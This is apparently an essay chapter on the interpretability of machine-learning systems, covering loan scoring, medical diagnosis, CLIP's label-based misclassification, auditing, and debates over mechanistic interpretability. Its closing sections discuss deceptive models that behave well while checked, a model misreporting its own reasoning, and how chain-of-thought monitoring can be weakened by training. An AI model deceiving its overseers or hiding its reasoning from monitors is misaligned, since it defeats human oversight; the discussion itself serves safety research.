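Even if the comparison with people is fair, the conclusion doesn't follow when one of the two is easier to improve. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) illustrates this with the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. In intentional terms, the stabilising system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That description is accurate but doesn't help prevent another crash. The useful explanation is that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned.

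Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design explanations can matter for people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than a desire to insult people would. But people usually can't trace a person's decision to the wiring of their brain, and they can't easily rewire it. Engineers can examine and change an algorithm, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold them more responsible for what it does. They also mention a further reason, without developing it, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy.

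The Boeing case shows that investigators need access to the design after a malfunction. It doesn't show that Anna needs the same access. Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is closer to her case, because it concerns systems that are working properly. They imagine an image classifier that identifies dogs partly by the quantity

$$\frac{x_1^7\, x_4\, \sqrt[3]{x_5}}{x_2^3},$$

where each $x$ is the colour value of one pixel. They call a system a proper black box if nobody can find out what "beliefs" or "reasons" such quantities correspond to. No explanation in terms of reasons is then available, so people have to rely on the design.

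This is a purely formal concept, and the formula makes some of its behaviour easy to predict. Doubling $x_1$ multiplies the quantity by 128, while doubling $x_2$ divides it by 8. But the formula doesn't show why the quantity should have anything to do with dogs.

Günther and Kasirzadeh call such systems ineliminably opaque. This seems too strong, because their formula is invented and a feature that looks meaningless today may make sense after months of study, as many of InceptionV1's did. Still, a bank that can't yet say what $z$ means can't give Anna a practical reason based on it. It could only make one up, which Zerilli and colleagues criticise people for doing.

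The two sides may not disagree much. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli says that an explanation in terms of reasons will often be enough if it tracks the system's behaviour, and discusses when people need deeper explanations. An explanation that mentioned only debt wouldn't track the bank's behaviour, since it couldn't account for Ben. There is also a practical reason to ask more of the bank's network than of one loan officer, because an officer's prejudice affects the applicants that officer sees, while a mistake in $z$ affects everyone who applies.

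### Accuracy and interpretability in medicine

Doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted this.

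Opponents of a general interpretability requirement conclude that regulators should treat a diagnostic network rather like a drug. Trials would show how accurate it is at a specific task, and hospitals would use it only for that task. On this view, choosing a less accurate system because doctors can understand it puts patients at risk. If a network finds 95 of every 100 cancers on a set of scans and a simpler system finds 90, the simpler one misses five more.

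But a scan reader helps patients only if doctors act on what it finds. Suppose doctors follow 90 per cent of the simpler system's correct warnings but only 80 per cent of the network's, because they can't see the reasons for the network's warnings. Of every 100 patients with cancer, 81 would then be treated if doctors used the simpler system, and 76 if they used the network. These figures are invented, and doctors might instead trust a clear explanation too much. A trial could show which happens if it measured patients' outcomes as well as the system's accuracy.

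One network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern it had learned was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances. But a hospital that used these predictions to decide who could safely go home might have sent away some of its most vulnerable patients. The researchers who noticed the pattern preferred a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

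Opponents of an interpretability requirement reply that the prediction was correct for patients receiving standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose. They are right, but someone first had to notice that the purposes differed. A doctor was able to notice from one readable sentence, "asthma lowers the predicted risk". A trial of the wrong use might also have revealed the danger, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

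The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals and banks usually don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that one must necessarily be traded for the other, and recommends building interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation produced afterwards is often a second, simpler model that copies most of the first one's behaviour. It can't match the first model in every case, or it would be the same model. At Anna's bank, any copy that used only debt would have to treat Anna and Ben alike, so it would be wrong about one of them.

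Zerilli and colleagues, by contrast, say that deep networks tend to outperform more inspectable methods. Which side is right probably depends on the data. A bank's records already have meaningful columns such as income and missed payments, so a simple model that uses them directly may lose little accuracy. A scan's raw data are pixels, and turning them into signs doctors already recognise may lose other useful information. Where an interpretable model is just as accurate, though, a bank or hospital seems to have little reason to prefer an opaque one.

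### What an operator has to foresee

Someone who supervises a system has to know when to distrust it, and average accuracy is little help with that. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests wouldn't have predicted this. Highlighting the label's pixels wouldn't have explained the error either, because it wouldn't show why the model relied on the word instead of the fruit.

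Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. The finding made it easy to explain and predict CLIP's mistakes when an object has the name of something else written on it. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport used a system with a similar weakness to scan for weapons. They argue that safety requires some understanding of how a system's parts work together, since nobody can test every possible input.

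The airport's operator wouldn't need most of that understanding. An operator warned that the system "may confuse an object with the words written on it" would know to check bags with large labels. Researchers needed to know about the neurons to write that warning, but the operator can use it without having heard of them. Once someone had thought of the problem, anyone could test for it with pen and paper.

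Practice can also make an operator better at spotting errors, much as a radiologist learns to recognise bad images. But this works only for common mistakes, and an operator who sees one serious failure in ten years won't learn to recognise it. A formal guarantee would be better for rare failures, provided it covered the conditions at the airport. A proof about clean photographs of single objects would not apply to a crowded suitcase.

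### What an auditor has to verify

An auditor usually starts with a specific claim, such as the bank's assurance that more debt never improves an applicant's score. The formula counts $d$ against the applicant, but this doesn't guarantee the claim, because the network computes $z$ from transactions that include loan repayments. If $z$ falls by 1 for every percentage point of extra debt, each extra point raises the score by $-0.8 + 1 = 0.2$.

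The bank's claim is true only if $z$ never falls by more than 0.8 for each extra point of debt. A program might be able to prove this from the network's weights, as the compact proofs did for networks that find the largest of four numbers. The auditor could then confirm the claim without anyone knowing what $z$ means. A label for $z$, such as "irregular spending", would be much weaker evidence, because it might fit the examples someone had looked at but fail for other applicants.

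European guidance makes some allowance for this difference between audiences. Zerilli and colleagues cite draft guidance on the GDPR by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of data protection authorities. The group said that a complex mathematical explanation isn't generally relevant, but that organisations should provide one if experts need it to verify how a decision is made.

Some claims are harder to state than the one about debt. If the bank says that its system doesn't discriminate, the auditor has to decide what that means. It could mean equal approval rates for two groups, or equal approval rates for the people in each group who would repay, and a system can meet one standard while failing the other. To choose between them, the auditor needs to understand the loans and the people affected, but doesn't need a picture of the network. If the system fails the chosen test, the bank will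 probably need to know what $z$ responds to before it can fix the problem.

### What a scientist hopes to learn

A scientist would learn almost nothing about eye disease from a proof that a network is right about 95 per cent of eye scans. They would want to know which features of the scans the network uses, and whether those features reveal something about the disease. Intelligibility therefore seems essential, but the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that models of the brain have to sacrifice some of it for accuracy. She compares a simple 1986 method for estimating arm movements from brain activity, which is easy to understand but makes false assumptions, with a recurrent network from 2012 that predicts well but is opaque.

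Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that understanding a model and understanding the world are different things. A network can be hard to understand and still teach scientists a great deal about the brain, if they are willing to put in the work of interpreting it. By their account, scientists understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can do three things:

- make rough predictions about it without exact calculation
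- answer a wide range of questions about it in detail
- intervene on it, or at least describe how one could

These are abilities that people can acquire gradually, so a concept that is only a formula at first may be a good place for a scientist to start. Chirimuuta objects that even if researchers wrote down every equation in a trained network, there would be too many non-linear terms for anyone to understand. Crook and Kästner accept that this may be true of the model, but answer that it doesn't matter as long as people can still work out what the model reveals about the brain. But that probably requires a shorter description of the equations, which may not always exist.

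Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out in *Do DNNs explain the visual system* that a scientist may be puzzled by the model or by how it relates to the brain. Someone could understand every layer of an image network and still not know whether the brain does anything similar, because researchers often connect the two with a statistical fit between the network's activations and the firing of real neurons. Better interpretability methods would help the scientist understand the model, but relating it to the brain would still require experiments on brains.

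They add that scientists can learn to find a model intelligible, as physicists did with matrix mechanics. So a scientist can reasonably accept a concept that takes years to learn, but Anna can't wait that long for an explanation of her loan.

### Whether interpretability should be a safety priority

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field should get fewer resources because it probably won't succeed. They compare studying AI models to meteorology, which doesn't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and to psychology, which doesn't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. They suggest that if such compression were possible, nobody would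 have needed such a large model.

The network that learned modular addition supports part of this argument, because a sum of five cosines could replace it. Nobody expects to replace a language model with a paragraph, but people who want to make a model safer rarely need to explain all of it. They may want to know only whether it detected that some search results were fake, and the answer can be short even if the model is enormous.

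The point about exceptions is harder to answer. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, and these are often the dangerous ones. The compact proofs had the same difficulty, because what the explanation left out could add up to a large error.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record, citing a 2020 study in which one kind of saliency map barely changed when researchers gave layers of the model random weights. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how their Chinchilla model did a single task. The parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results, including that they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote.

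Some critics conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". Later research makes this look too harsh. For example, the Jacobian lens gave signs that a model had recognised search results as fabricated, though its reply never mentioned this. But a useful clue like this doesn't show that interpretability can make a model reliably safe.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers identify such a pattern for a property like honesty and then strengthen or weaken it. They report that Hendrycks and others have used this method to make models more honest and harder to manipulate. Representation engineering also involves looking inside the network, and a pattern that stands for honesty is a feature in the same sense as a curve detector. Hendrycks and Hiscott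 disagree with mechanistic interpretability researchers mainly about whether to also trace the separate steps of a computation.

Some interpretability researchers have also lowered their aims. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which focuses on proxy tasks related to safety. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to the pragmatic approach in late 2025. A pragmatic researcher might ask whether looking inside a model helps detect harmful requests, and would use a simple probe if it worked better than a sparse autoencoder. A direction in the activations that nobody can picture is good enough for this purpose if it reliably detects the requests.

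There is still a good argument for the ambitious approach, which is that researchers can test only for failures they have thought of. Barez and colleagues warn that a deceptive model, which behaves well while people are checking, may get past both training on human ratings and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Researchers could practise on a model they have trained to deceive, but a model that became deceptive by itself might work differently. A more complete understanding would help with failures nobody expected. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers can achieve this for a large model, and the record so far gives them some reason to.

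### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. This seems to be the easiest kind of intelligibility to get, because a safety team can read the text, or have another program read it, without special knowledge of the network. If a model writes that it will delete records to hide a mistake, the team can stop it.

The text is useful only if it reports reasoning that the model relies on. A model may reach its answer in one way and describe another, like the model that gave a false account of how it had added two numbers. People also accept a reason partly because it sounds like something they would have said, as Zerilli and colleagues argue in the case of loan officers, and language models are very good at producing such reasons.

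Written steps can still be part of the computation, as they seemed to be when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did mathematics without much of its J-space. If a problem is too long to solve internally, a model may have to write out some of its work, where people can read it. The safety team therefore has more reason to trust written reasoning about a complicated plan than a one-line explanation of a simple answer.

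A researcher can change a step in a model's written reasoning to test whether the model uses it. If the researcher changes the cost of parts from £42 to £52, the final total should rise by £10. If the total stays the same, the model either detected the change or got the figure from somewhere else. If the total rises, the model used the step, but it may also have used information that it never wrote down.

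Monitoring can also become less effective as models change. Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward readable reasoning, so the text might become shorter or use words in unusual ways, as with "lack". Training that penalises suspicious sentences may remove the sentences without changing what the model does. A safety team that read only the text might then see fewer warning signs and wrongly conclude that the model had become safer. Checking the activations as well would make this mistake less likely, even if some of what the team found there had no name.
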